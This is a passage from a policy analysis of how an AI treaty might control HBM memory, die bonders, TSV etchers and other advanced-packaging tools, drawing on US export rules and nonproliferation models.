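The classification makes little difference to sales to China, because 3B991 is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. That control requires a licence for destinations such as Iran and North Korea. The 10-micrometre limit in 3B991 would not help a treaty either, since both Besi machines in the table are more accurate than that.

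US officials can still stop a sale because of the customer. Some Chinese companies are on the Entity List, the US register of restricted buyers, and rules issued in December 2024 extended US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made chip tools intended for some of them. A separate rule requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, but it generally leaves out sites that only assemble, test or package chips, which are the sites most likely to buy a bonder on its own.

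The November 2026 rule doesn't seem to have changed this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it covers data centres, exports of AI chips, foundries and packaging houses. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the affected entries as those for AI chips, the computers containing them, and related software and technology. The rule therefore restricts what certain packaging houses may ship, but not the machines they buy. The MATCH Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would press allied governments to adopt countrywide controls on chipmaking equipment.

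### Two sample entries

Both entries below are hypothetical. The first uses the wording of the trigger list:

- Machines especially designed or prepared for stacking memory dies into HBM, or for joining HBM to an AI processor or its interposer.
- Explanatory note: these machines may include heads that heat and cool during each placement, tools that keep dies thinner than 50 micrometres flat, and software for building stacks of eight or more dies.

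The second uses technical parameters, like the dual-use list. It covers automatic machines that place individual dies at 20 or more an hour and meet either of these conditions:

- accuracy of 3 micrometres or better, measured over a small area, and either a heated head that can press with 100 newtons or more, or the ability to place dies thinner than 45 micrometres
- accuracy of 0.5 micrometres or better

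The minimum speed is low because a buyer could otherwise avoid the control by using many slow machines. At 20 dies an hour, one bonder could build about 13,000 twelve-die stacks a year, enough for about 1,700 AI chips with eight stacks each.

| Machine | Should a treaty control it? | Purpose entry | Parameter entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanmi TC Bonder 4 | Yes | Covered | Very likely covered |
| Besi 8800 TC advanced | Yes | Open to dispute | Covered |
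| Besi hybrid bonder (8800 Chameo ultra plus AC) | Yes | Open to dispute | Covered |
| Besi 8800 FC Quantum advX | No | Not covered | Not covered |
| University of Leeds bonder | No | Not covered | Not covered, because it is semi-automatic and slow |

The purpose entry works best on Hanmi's machine, because the company makes it for HBM4 production. *한미반도체, HBM TC본더 넘어 2.5D 패키징 공략 본격화* (조, 2026) reports that sales have grown as memory companies started mass production this year. *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the company's next model, the Wide TC Bonder, will handle larger memory dies and is due in 2027. Hanmi also sells machines for joining processors and memory on interposers, so an entry that mentioned only stacking would miss half of the assembly. Hanmi could rename its machines, but it would be harder to change drawings and test records agreed with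 a memory company.

Besi markets its machines more broadly. It presents the 8800 TC advanced as a machine for packages with through-silicon vias in general, and Besi's *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC* advertises the hybrid bonder for advanced packaging and high-end modules. An exporter could cite those descriptions to argue that neither machine was especially designed for AI. Under a case-by-case rule like the one for graphite, whether a bonder was controlled would again depend on the customer.

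The parameter entry covers both the 8800 TC advanced and current hybrid bonders, however manufacturers market them. The 8800 TC advanced meets the first condition with its 2-micrometre accuracy, heated head and 250-newton force. Current hybrid bonders place dies to around 0.1 micrometres, so they easily meet the second. The advX may be accurate enough, but it lacks the force, and its data sheet lists 50 micrometres as the thinnest die it can place. A manufacturer might list 50 for a machine that can handle 40, so inspectors would have to test one with thin sample dies.

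The drawback is that the parameter entry also covers bonders bought for gaming processors and ordinary servers. Those buyers would need a licence and an end-use statement, as buyers of accurate milling machines do now. That would be tolerable for equipment that factories order in dozens. A near-automatic refusal, like the one the United States applies to HBM exports to China, would be much harder to justify for a machine with so many other uses.

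Neither entry covers wafer-to-wafer bonders. A treaty could list them by alignment accuracy, but the flash memory and camera industries already depend on very accurate ones, so no obvious threshold would leave those industries unaffected.

A buyer could also convert an unlisted machine. Besi's flip-chip, fan-out and thermocompression models belong to one product family and take up the same 1,600 by 1,200 mm of floor, so a customs officer could not tell them apart by size. The buyer might import the flip-chip version and later fit a stronger, heated head. The treaty would need to list those heads separately, along with software that unlocks greater accuracy or force. For the software, it could follow the December 2024 rule, which puts a key that unlocks a controlled machine under the same entry as the machine, or under the matching software entry.

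## Could the tools that make interposers be listed without catching ordinary chipmaking?

A factory that made good processors twenty years ago would own most of the machines needed to make an interposer. A treaty that listed all those machines would cover most of the chip industry. To avoid that, it would have to list only the tools for steps that ordinary chipmaking seldom needs, and most of those steps involve through-silicon vias (TSVs).

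### From a blank wafer to an interposer

The foundry starts with a plain silicon wafer about 775 micrometres thick and etches the vias partway into it. A typical via is 10 micrometres wide and 100 deep. Most etching tools switch every few seconds between a gas that removes silicon and a gas that coats the hole with a protective film, so the hole gets deeper without getting much wider. The switching leaves small ripples on the wall, which were smaller than 40 nanometres in a process described in Chip Scale Review (2023). In that process, the engineers then stripped the remaining light-sensitive coating with an oxygen plasma, washed the wafer, and lined the holes with about 1 micrometre of insulating oxide.

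A deposition tool adds a barrier metal, which keeps copper out of the silicon, and a thin seed layer of copper. A plating bath fills each hole with copper from the bottom up, and a polishing machine removes the excess. The foundry then builds a few layers of copper wiring on top, as it would on any chip.

The wires on an interposer can be coarse because there is plenty of room for them. Micron's HBM3E stack is 11 mm wide and has 1,024 data lines. If all of them left along one side in a single layer, each would have almost 11 micrometres of space. HBM4 has twice as many lines, so each would have about half as much. Power, ground and control connections need room too, but a wire on a silicon interposer is only about 0.4 micrometres wide. That is more than ten times as wide as the finest wires in an advanced processor, and scanners designed in the 1990s can print it.

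The last steps come after the bonder has attached the processor and memory. The packaging company glues the top of the assembly to a carrier and grinds the silicon from the back, stopping a few micrometres short of the vias because the grinding wheel would smear the copper across the silicon if it touched it. A plasma tool then removes enough silicon to leave the copper tips sticking out, a step called the reveal. The company then insulates the back and adds solder bumps.

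### Packages without a full interposer

An ordinary laminated substrate has lines and gaps of roughly 10 micrometres each, which is too coarse to connect an HBM stack in one layer. Organic wiring layers, made of copper and polymer, narrow them to about 2 micrometres each. A packaging company can build these layers on a carrier without using a silicon wafer or etching TSVs.

Another option is to put silicon only where two dies meet. These small pieces, called bridges, carry the dense wiring, and a cheaper material fills the rest. Intel embeds its bridges in the substrate, while TSMC embeds them in an organic layer. Bridges make large packages easier to build. A scanner exposes at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, so a foundry has to join several exposures to make a larger silicon interposer, and a large, thin sheet of silicon bends and cracks easily.

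Manufacturers are also developing glass layers and rectangular panels. Cutting large rectangular interposers from a panel wastes less material than cutting them from a round wafer, and glass stays flatter than polymer. Manufacturers usually make the holes in glass with a laser followed by a chemical bath, so they don't need a silicon etcher for that step.

| Layer under the processor and memory | AI chips that use it |
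|---|---|
| Full silicon interposer | Nvidia H100 and H200, AMD MI300X, Huawei Ascend 910B |
| Silicon bridges in an organic layer | Nvidia Blackwell and, reportedly, Rubin |
| Silicon bridges in the substrate | Intel Data Center GPU Max |
| Organic wiring layers | Amazon Trainium2 |
| Glass or panel | No widely sold AI chip is publicly known to use either |

An entry covering only silicon interposer tools would miss Trainium2 and become less effective as more designs moved to bridges. TSV tools are a better target because every HBM stack contains TSVs, regardless of what it sits on.

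### The US entry for etching vias

The entry that comes closest to the NSG's dual-use style is 3B001.c.4, which the Bureau of Industry and Security added in December 2024. It covers equipment designed for etching TSVs that meets all of these conditions:

- a silicon etch rate above 7 micrometres a minute
- a variation in depth across the wafer of 2% or less
- an aspect ratio, the depth of the hole divided by its width, of at least 10:1

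The bureau chose the ratio because it believes that 10:1 describes the vias in advanced packaging and leaves out those in older processes. Some camera sensor packages, for instance, have vias about as wide as they are deep. The other two conditions describe a production machine, since a factory needs speed for throughput and uniform depth for yield. In *The leading etch*, Steve Lassig of the toolmaker Lam Research likewise writes that a high etch rate considerably affects the cost of using TSVs, though the shape of the hole also matters.

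The examples below assume that the tool meets the conditions on speed and evenness. *Process development and optimization for high-aspect ratio through-silicon via (TSV) etch* reports on vias of 6 by 55 and 3 by 50 micrometres. Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2015) also made vias of 3 by 50. An older conference abstract, *Exploring High AR 2μm TSV (25:1)*, covers narrower ones.

| Via | Aspect ratio | Meets the 10:1 condition? |
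|---|---|---|
| 100 µm wide, 100 µm deep (camera sensor package) | 1:1 | No |
| 11 µm wide, 100 µm deep | 9.1:1 | No |
| 6 µm wide, 55 µm deep | 9.2:1 | No |
| 10 µm wide, 100 µm deep (typical interposer) | 10:1 | Yes |
| 3 µm wide, 50 µm deep | 16.7:1 | Yes |
| 2 µm wide, 50 µm deep | 25:1 | Yes |

The typical interposer's vias are exactly at the limit, and widening them by one micrometre takes them below it. A designer can also get under the limit by making the wafer thinner. *Blanket Silicon Etch for Lower Cost TSV* (2021), by the toolmaker SPTS, explains that narrower vias have a higher aspect ratio unless the wafer is thinned to match. Memory makers are already thinning their dies to fit more of them into a stack. A via 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep is at the 10:1 limit, but a via of the same width in a 40-micrometre die is only 8:1. Some future HBM could therefore fall below the limit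 without anyone trying to avoid it.

Classifying the tool by the vias its buyer plans to make would be a mistake, because the aspect ratio depends partly on the recipe, which a customer can change after delivery. The work on vias of 6 by 55 micrometres, which fall below the 10:1 limit, went on to demonstrate 3 by 50, which exceeds it. The conference abstract describes an industrial etch chamber in which the researchers pulsed the power and varied the settings during the etch to work on ratios of up to 25:1. The US wording refers to equipment "having" a via aspect ratio, although the ratio is a property of the hole. A treaty would do better to cover tools "capable of" 10:1, borrowing the NSG's phrase for aluminium tubes, and to name a test wafer.

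The entry's condition on evenness allows variation of up to and including 2%, but the bureau's explanation describes it as less than 2%. The entry also gives no formula for calculating the variation. If the holes on a wafer range from 98 to 102 micrometres deep, the full range is 4% of the average, but engineers often quote half the range, which is 2%. The same tool would be outside the entry by the first method and inside it by the second. The NSG avoided this kind of dispute over machine tools by citing an international test standard.

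Speed is the weakest of the three conditions. The toolmaker SAMCO's *Deep Silicon Trench/Via Hole Etching using Bosch Process* advertises more than 55 micrometres a minute for a process that makes both TSVs and the tiny mechanical sensors in phones and cars. Etch rates also fall as holes get narrower and deeper, so a rate means little unless the hole's width and depth are given. A buyer who stayed just under the limit would lose little time, since a 100-micrometre via takes about 15 minutes at 6.5 micrometres a minute and about 14 at the limit.

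One such chamber, running 8,000 hours a year, could etch about 31,000 wafers. If 25 large interposers fit on a wafer, that is enough for about 780,000 AI chips. Loading, cleaning and faulty wafers might halve that number. Even then, two slow chambers could etch the interposers for the 600,000 AI chips that AI Frontiers estimated Chinese memory might supply in 2026.

Many of these tools would meet a purpose test, but that test alone would not single out AI uses. Applied Materials describes its Centura Silvia system as "specifically designed" for the deep etching that connects stacked chips, but those chips could also be AMD's processors with stacked cache or large server memory modules. The US entry still needs the words "designed for", because an etcher built for the deep trenches in ordinary memory can make vias up to about 10 micrometres deep with little adaptation.

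Exporting these tools to any buyer in China requires a licence. If none of the bureau's end-use or end-user rules applies, it reviews the application case by case instead of presuming refusal. This is similar to how NSG governments treat a dual-use machine, although the NSG's factors include nothing like a fixed list of countries.

### The US entry for exposing vias

Entry 3B001.c.3 covers the plasma tools that do the reveal. It sets no numbers. A tool is listed if it etches mainly in one direction and has all four of these features:

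- two or more independent radio-frequency power sources
- two or more independent gas sources
- a way to compensate for differences in wafer thickness
- a sensor that detects when the via tips appear

The bureau explained the last two. Grinding leaves a wafer slightly thicker in some places than in others, and a tool that etched evenly would expose some vias too far before it reached the rest. The sensor lets the tool stop once it has removed a precise thickness. The bureau did not explain the power and gas sources, but separate ones probably let the tool etch the centre and the edge at different rates.

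Uneven depth in the original holes adds to the problem. If 100-micrometre vias vary by 2 micrometres either way, the deepest reach 4 micrometres closer to the back of the wafer than the shallowest. The reveal tool has to uncover the shallow ones without breaking the insulation around the deep ones. The two entries work well together because a factory with a poor via etcher needs a better reveal tool.

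Features are easier to check than performance, because an inspector can open the machine and look, but they are also easier to leave out. A tool that stops after a set time, without a sensor, falls outside the entry, and the buyer could fit a sensor later. The treaty would have to list the sensor and the software that uses it separately. The entry also covers only dry etching, so a factory could avoid it by dissolving the last of the silicon in a chemical bath, which is harder to control on uneven wafers, if it accepted more waste.

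The remaining tools are fairly specific to stacked chips. SPTS's *Etch and Deposition Solutions for 2.5D/3D Packaging* names via etching, via reveal and wafer thinning as the critical processes for packages with through-silicon vias (TSVs), and a maker of only ordinary chips has no TSVs to reveal. The entry would still cover makers of stacked server memory and stacked processors.

### The other tools on the line

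Nearly every chipmaker thins its wafers. *The Commerce Control List*, on the US government's eCFR site, includes equipment specially designed to process the backs of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres and then separate them. It is in 3B991, a lightly controlled entry that also covers some die bonders. An interposer ground to exactly 100 micrometres falls just outside the limit. Lowering the limit would not help, because makers of flash memory and power chips grind their wafers thinner than an interposer.

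Temporary bonding, the step that glues a wafer to its carrier, is more promising. The grinder levels the stack relative to the carrier, so wherever the glue is 3 micrometres too thick, the silicon ends up 3 micrometres too thin. A treaty could list machines that keep the thickness of the glued stack within a small tolerance across a 300 mm wafer. That would leave out simpler machines but still cover some that power-chip makers and ordinary packaging houses buy for their own thin wafers.

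The US list covers plating tools designed for cobalt, which some manufacturers use in the smallest connections of advanced chips. Vias need copper, as does the wiring of most modern chips. Zhang and colleagues had to improve the copper plating, as well as the etch, the lining and the seed layer, to make their narrow vias. A treaty could try to separate via plating from ordinary wiring by listing machines that can fill a hole ten times as deep as it is wide without leaving voids. But the additives in the bath and the way the operator varies the current matter as much as the machine, so a buyer could import a general plating tool and develop the recipe at home.

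Lithography scanners that can print interposer wires could not be listed without also catching ordinary chipmaking. The US entry covers scanners with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more only if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align each layer to within 1.5 nanometres. It defines feature size as a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how much light the lens gathers. A scanner with water between lens and wafer has an aperture of 1.35, which gives 36 nanometres, while a dry one at 0.93 gives 52. An older scanner with a wavelength of 365 nanometres and an aperture of 0.6 gives 152 and can still print interposer wires. The feature size limit would have to more than triple to cover that scanner, and it would then cover nearly every scanner in use.

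Some packaging scanners expose an area larger than 26 by 33 mm, and a treaty could use exposure area as a parameter. A foundry that couldn't buy one of these scanners would join smaller exposures instead, which would take longer.

Inspection has the same problem as lithography. The bureau's 2024 entry covers tools that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned 300 mm wafers, because the bureau considers that ability critical for advanced chips. A much cruder tool finds most of the defects that matter on an interposer with wires 400 nanometres wide. X-ray machines that detect voids inside vias and solder joints also check circuit boards and car electronics.

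Design software is easier to separate from ordinary chipmaking. The December 2024 rule added an entry, 3D992.b, for software that lays out packages with several chips, if it can handle complex three-dimensional layouts and simulate problems such as weakened signals and electrical interference. Designers of server and gaming processors use it too, but a company that makes only single-chip packages does not need it.

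### Why the packaging step is a poor dividing line

Chipmakers call building circuits on a wafer the front end, and cutting, assembling and packaging the chips the back end. A treaty that listed only back-end equipment would miss the tools that make interposers, because foundries make them with front-end machines even though they are used in packaging. *Etch and Dry Strip*, by MKS, which supplies toolmakers, describes new etching, deposition and cleaning problems in advanced packaging for "both front-end foundries and back-end packaging suppliers".

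The Bureau of Industry and Security had the same difficulty with a rule about companies that build chipmaking tools. Exporters need a licence to send goods on the US control list to China and other restricted destinations if the goods are for developing or producing certain listed tools there. Until December 2024, a note limited this rule to front-end equipment. The bureau deleted the limit so that exporters would no longer have to work out which kind of tool a customer was making, and to reduce the risk that a customer would claim to be making back-end tools but use the parts for front-end tools covered by the same entry.

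Suppose a Chinese toolmaker orders listed gas valves for a machine that etches vias in interposers. The same valves might fit a machine that etches transistors. Under the old note, the exporter had to judge whether a via etcher counted as front-end equipment, and much depended on what the customer said. Now the exporter needs a licence in either case, provided the tool is on the list. The bureau asked companies to name entries for equipment that has no front-end use, so that it could exclude them from the rule.

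The bureau still separates fabrication from packaging in its rule on advanced chip factories, which generally excludes packaging sites, but even there the boundary is hard to maintain. Since December 2024 it has warned exporters about buildings physically connected to an advanced chip factory, if chips can pass between them during production. When it decides whether a foreign-made tool contains a chip that brings the tool under US jurisdiction, it counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of making that chip.

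Stacking, a back-end step, can turn ordinary memory into advanced memory under the 2024 rule. The rule defined advanced memory partly by storage density, with a limit of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre for a chip or a whole stack. A 24-gigabyte stack of HBM3E that covers 121 square millimetres has a density of about 1.6. One of its eight dies, spread over the same area, would have a density of about 0.2, which is under the limit.

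A treaty entry for "equipment for packaging AI chips" would bring back the question that the bureau removed from its toolmaker rule. A laboratory can test whether an etcher makes 10:1 holes, but not whether the buyer will use the machine for interposers. Naming the packaging step would be more useful in a licence, which could state what the buyer may do with the machine and where.

### Placing each tool

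The table below is a design exercise for a hypothetical treaty. It leaves out bonders, which the sample entries in the previous section cover. "Trigger tier" means the item meets the test of being especially designed or prepared for AI packages, and "parameter tier" means a measurable limit could separate the item from most ordinary production.

| Tool | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Masks for an AI chip's interposer | Trigger tier | The pattern belongs to one product |
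| Via etcher | Parameter tier | Aspect ratio separates it from most older uses, if the treaty names a test |
| Via-reveal etcher | Parameter tier | Its combination of features has little use without TSVs |
| Temporary bonder for 300 mm wafers | Parameter tier | Thickness control separates it from simpler machines, but some power-chip makers would need licences |
| Design software for multi-chip packages | Parameter tier | Single-chip packages do not need it |
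| Grinder | Neither | Flash and power chips need thinner wafers than interposers do |
| Copper plating tool | Neither | The result depends heavily on the recipe |
| Lithography scanner | Neither | Almost any scanner is good enough |
| Inspection tool | Neither | Interposers need less than ordinary advanced chips do |

Masks, the patterned plates through which a scanner projects a design, are the only item in the trigger tier. The general-purpose machines on the line don't qualify because they can also make other things. The US list already controls masks designed for certain listed integrated circuits. An exporter could argue that an interposer isn't an integrated circuit because it has no transistors, so a treaty would have to name interposer masks expressly. The control would be easy to apply but would achieve little. An interposer's wires are too coarse to need an advanced mask, so a local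 workshop could make one, and some packaging tools draw the pattern directly with a laser, without a mask.

The two etchers are the strongest candidates in the table, but the United States has already had to give up an etching entry once. That entry covered plasma etchers, and the US shared the control with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The US government dropped the entry in 2015, after SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, told it that tools of comparable quality were available from China in sufficient quantities (Federal Register, 2015). The etching controls now in force date from after 2022.

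## What conditions would an AI treaty attach to a listed item?

Most countries can buy a reactor coolant pump if they accept inspections, make government-level promises and agree to limits on resale. An AI treaty that put newer HBM on its trigger list would need similar conditions. As a design exercise, the table below gives a packaging equivalent for each of the NSG's main conditions.

| NSG condition | Equivalent for HBM stacks | Equivalent for a bonder or via etcher |
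|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on all nuclear material in the country | The country declares every site that joins HBM to processors, and inspectors compare stacks received with stacks in finished chips | Inspectors may visit the factory and see what the machine makes |
| Assurance from the buyer's government | One assurance for each chip model, covering many deliveries | None; the buying company signs a statement |
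| Consent to retransfer | The seller's government approves any change of packaging site | The seller's government approves resale or a move to another address |
| End-use statement | Designer, chip model, stacks per chip, number of chips, packaging site | Factory, products and planned output |
| Site check (optional for dual-use goods) | Count of finished chips, rejected packages and unused stacks | Serial number, location and installed options |

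### From nuclear plants to packaging lines

Full-scope safeguards cover a country's home-built nuclear plants as well as its imported ones, and an AI treaty would need similar coverage for packaging. A company might account for every SK hynix memory stack at one site while a second site joins Chinese-made stacks to the same type of processor. Inspectors who followed only the imported stacks would miss the second site, so the country would have to declare both. Licences for bonders would help find undeclared sites, because each licence lists an address.

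An assurance has to name a forbidden use. A government that buys a reactor pump promises not to make a nuclear explosive, but laws and proposals on AI usually set limits by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, as Ansari notes. Nobody at a packaging plant can tell what computation a chip will do years later. The assurance for a stack would therefore have to cover what people can observe at that stage: which chip it goes into, how many chips the designer makes, and who receives them. Any promise about training runs would attach to the finished chip.

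Requiring consent to retransfer raises the question of when the conditions on a memory stack end. A stack made in Korea may go to Taiwan for packaging, to Malaysia for testing and to a server factory in a fourth country before a data centre buys it. Under the US rules, the limits on loose memory apply until the bonding step, after which the limits on processors apply instead.

The conditions on a finished chip can last a long time. Under the US rule of November 2026, an AI chip stays under US control after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a new authorisation before it gives companies from China and other restricted countries remote access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H200 chips. Morrison Foerster notes that this control leaves out HBM. That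 makes sense because the memory is already inside the chip by then.

A treaty could copy this handover if each memory stack stayed in the memory records until it was bonded into a numbered chip and recorded as part of it.

The dual-use conditions need fewer changes for machines. A bonder stays in one place for years and its manufacturer's engineers come to service it, so an exporting government could easily check that it is at its stated address. The promise about replicas would matter more than it does for most goods, since Chinese toolmakers are trying to build their own bonders.

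### An American rule that counts stacks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already attaches conditions like these to older memory. Under BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, companies may send HBM2, which is under the rule's density limit, to China and other restricted countries without a licence. The companies have to follow a fixed route:

- The seller has its headquarters in the United States or a close ally, such as South Korea, and has no parent company in a restricted country.
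- The designer of the finished chip buys the stacks directly, without a distributor.
- The seller ships them straight to the packaging site. Only a freight or customs agent hired by that site may handle them on the way.
- The site is not in a restricted country at a factory that makes advanced chips.
- The finished chip stays below the limits for AI processors.

This leaves fewer places for a false customer to hide, though a shell company could still pose as a designer.

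The next step depends on who owns the packaging house. If its headquarters are in the United States, a close ally or one of a second group of places that includes Taiwan, it confirms in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent the chips to the named designer. Any other packaging house has to send the finished chips back to the exporter, which forwards them only after checking that they contain the same number of stacks as it shipped. The exporter can therefore verify the count itself instead of relying on a written confirmation. The companies have to keep these records, but the government sees them only if it asks.

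A difference of more than 1% between the two counts is a red flag, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines as a sign that goods may be going to an improper user, use or destination. The exporter may not release the chips or send more HBM to that designer or packaging site until it resolves the red flag. If it cannot, it must report to BIS the quantities, the names and the steps taken within 60 days of finding the difference. The 1% test applies only when the chips come back, and a packaging house on the trusted route gives its written confirmation without it.

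### What a 1% margin allows

Suppose a treaty applied the same test to newer memory, and a designer bought 80,000 stacks for a chip that uses eight. With no packaging losses, that would make 10,000 chips. The exporter would have no red flag if one per cent of the shipment, or 800 stacks, went missing, and those stacks would be enough for 100 chips.

The margin grows with the number of stacks traded. For the 13 million stacks that Chinese companies reportedly bought from Samsung, the margin would be 130,000 stacks, or 16,250 chips.

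A site that kept 700 stacks from each of ten shipments of 80,000 would have 7,000, enough for 875 chips, without ever setting off the flag, because each shortfall would be under 0.9%. Adding the shipments together would not help, because the percentage stays the same. A treaty could add a fixed ceiling, for instance 1,000 missing stacks for one designer in any twelve months. This site would exceed it on the second shipment.

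### What rejected packages do to the count

The exception has no separate rule for packages that fail their final test. The exporter compares the number of stacks it sent with the number in the finished chips it gets back, so a failed package that stays at the packaging site presumably counts as eight missing stacks. The failure rates below are illustrative because companies rarely publish real ones.

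| Packages that fail, out of 10,000 | Stacks inside them | Red flag? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 400 | No, and another 400 stacks could go missing unnoticed |
| 100 (1%) | 800 | No, but one more missing stack would raise it |
| 200 (2%) | 1,600 | Yes |
| 500 (5%) | 4,000 | Yes |

At a failure rate of 5%, an honest packaging house would set off the flag on every shipment. The exporter would ask why, and the house would truthfully answer that 500 packages had failed. After a few such exchanges, the real margin would be whatever failure rate the exporter found believable. If only 400 packages had failed and the house reported 500, it could keep 800 stacks, the same number the 1% margin allows, and have a plausible explanation for the shortfall. Tightening the limit below 1% would only produce more false alarms.

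Some rejected packages are also still usable. Chip companies routinely sell processors with faulty parts switched off, and a package with one failed memory stack out of eight may still make a useful AI chip.

A treaty could require the packaging house to return its rejects along with the good chips, or to crush the rejects in front of an inspector. Inspectors would have to check that the rejects contained real memory, because a site could mount blank silicon in place of the memory stacks. An X-ray would show the difference, since a blank has no rows of joints between dies. Inspectors would not need to examine every reject. If 100 of 500 rejects were fakes, a random sample of 14 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one.

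The foundry's records provide another check. Each chip needs a known number of processor dies, so if the foundry delivered enough good dies for 10,000 chips, the packaging house should be able to show 10,000 packages, good or bad. Someone who diverted 800 stacks would also need spare processors to package with them. The check is weaker where one company both makes and packages the processors, as TSMC does, or where the spare processors come from a factory outside the treaty.

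### Who may vouch for a package

In January 2025 the bureau turned to the companies that do the packaging because, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry sees the die it makes but often not the finished package. Until then, the warning sign for foundries had been a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion and then hire a packaging house to build it into a product above the limits for AI chips. The foundry's contract might forbid it to study the design file.

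The rule shifted the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging house exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, the bureau presumes that it is an AI chip for data centres. The 2025 rule gave companies three ways to overcome this:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorised". The approved list began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Sony. An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of the friendly countries that BIS lists, and lets the foundry report on its orders to BIS every quarter.
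- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and attests that the whole package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging houses does the packaging and gives the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

Companies estimate the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the density its manufacturing process allows. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres counts as 20 billion, which is under the limit, but two such dies in one package count as 40 billion, which is over it. A foundry that sells the dies separately cannot know whether the customer plans to package them together, but the packaging house can.

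Other packaging houses may still package advanced chips for approved designers, but they can't clear a chip from a designer the bureau does not know. Officials drew up the list of 24 by considering each company's record on export controls, its ownership and its ability to prevent diversion. The committee that reviews new applicants considers whether it needs to visit the site first. A listed company can lose its place, and companies with a parent in a restricted country cannot apply.

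In November 2026 BIS stopped letting packaging houses clear some designers' chips by counting transistors. Foundries cannot do so either, so the designer itself has to be approved or authorised. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents the change as a way to oversee companies that use advanced chip factories in third countries. It applies to designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, China, Russia and other countries already under the chip controls, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. National Law Review adds that exporting an AI chip now requires a licence, whatever the destination, if its designer is neither approved nor authorised.

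The closure of the two routes targeted Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia that divided their designs to stay under the transistor limit and had them made in South Korea or Taiwan, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a South Korean technology newspaper. The report also says small designers without approved status had been the main users of the routes. Six of the 24 approved packaging houses are South Korean, and the report describes concern that they and Samsung's foundry will suffer.

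The new rule also affects designers in friendlier countries. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorised, so they need full approval immediately. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers that can be authorised more time, moving the deadline to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer has authorised status only if it has applied, and keeps it for 180 days from its application.

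A treaty that relied on approved packaging houses would have the same weakness. Vetting a house makes it less likely to lie about its count, but doesn't stop a customer from dividing a design so that an accurate count comes out just under the limit. The treaty would also need a check on the designer, and perhaps a limit on the total number of chips one designer may order.

### What treaty proposals say about the supply chain

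Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a country that lost access to state-of-the-art chips by breaching its safeguards could regain it by complying. Belfield expects the threat of losing access to work because chips go out of date within years or even months and so are hard to stockpile. But Chinese buyers thought memory was worth storing, as the 13 million Samsung stacks show.

The first step would be a registry that gives each chip a unique number. Belfield suggests that reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. None of these six companies makes HBM, and only TSMC packages AI chips for others on a large scale. A registry built on their reports would start with finished chips. If a packaging house made a chip from HBM stacks it had written off as rejects, the chip would never get a number. Adding the three main memory makers would let the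 registry start one step earlier, with the stacks themselves.

Next, Belfield would add random audits of suppliers "from fabs to data centres" and a chain of custody, which is a paper trail that makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. If 100 of 10,000 registered chips were missing, auditors would have to check a random sample of about 300 registered chips to have a 95% chance of finding that at least one was missing. They could not find unregistered chips this way, because they would not know to look for them.

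Belfield would also restrict the agreement to state-of-the-art chips and the very advanced equipment needed to make them. That might leave out the bonders and via etchers, because packaging doesn't require the newest models.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls further up the supply chain. The aim is a "Compute Pause Button", which would let governments stop any training run above an agreed size. Governments would track critical equipment and components, keep a global registry of computing hardware, require sellers to check their customers and limit chip production. HBM would be an obvious component to track.

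A production limit would also have to allow for rejects. If a treaty permitted a million chips a year with eight memory stacks each, and 5% of packages failed, the memory makers would have to ship about 8.4 million stacks. That allowance would cover more than 50,000 failed packages, and governments would have to trust someone's count of them.

Most of these mechanisms come from a 2024 paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt development of AI more capable than humans. In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training runs and verify the limits by tracking chips and checking how they are used. The agreement would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The 100 extra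 chips in the counting example would probably have several times that much computing power, so a treaty this strict could not accept a 1% margin at packaging sites.

Ansari observes that current export controls assume somebody can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Meters built into the chips might help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A treaty could start by counting stacks, which needs no new hardware inside the chip.

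### Who would do the counting

Under the American exception, the exporter does the counting, even though it wants to keep the customer. A government could send its own officials instead, but they would need the host country's permission to enter a packaging plant. Members of Belfield's international agency would agree in advance to give its inspectors a right of access, and the inspectors would not work for the seller or the seller's government. Because TSMC does most of this packaging, the agency could cover most of the trade by stationing inspectors permanently at a few plants.

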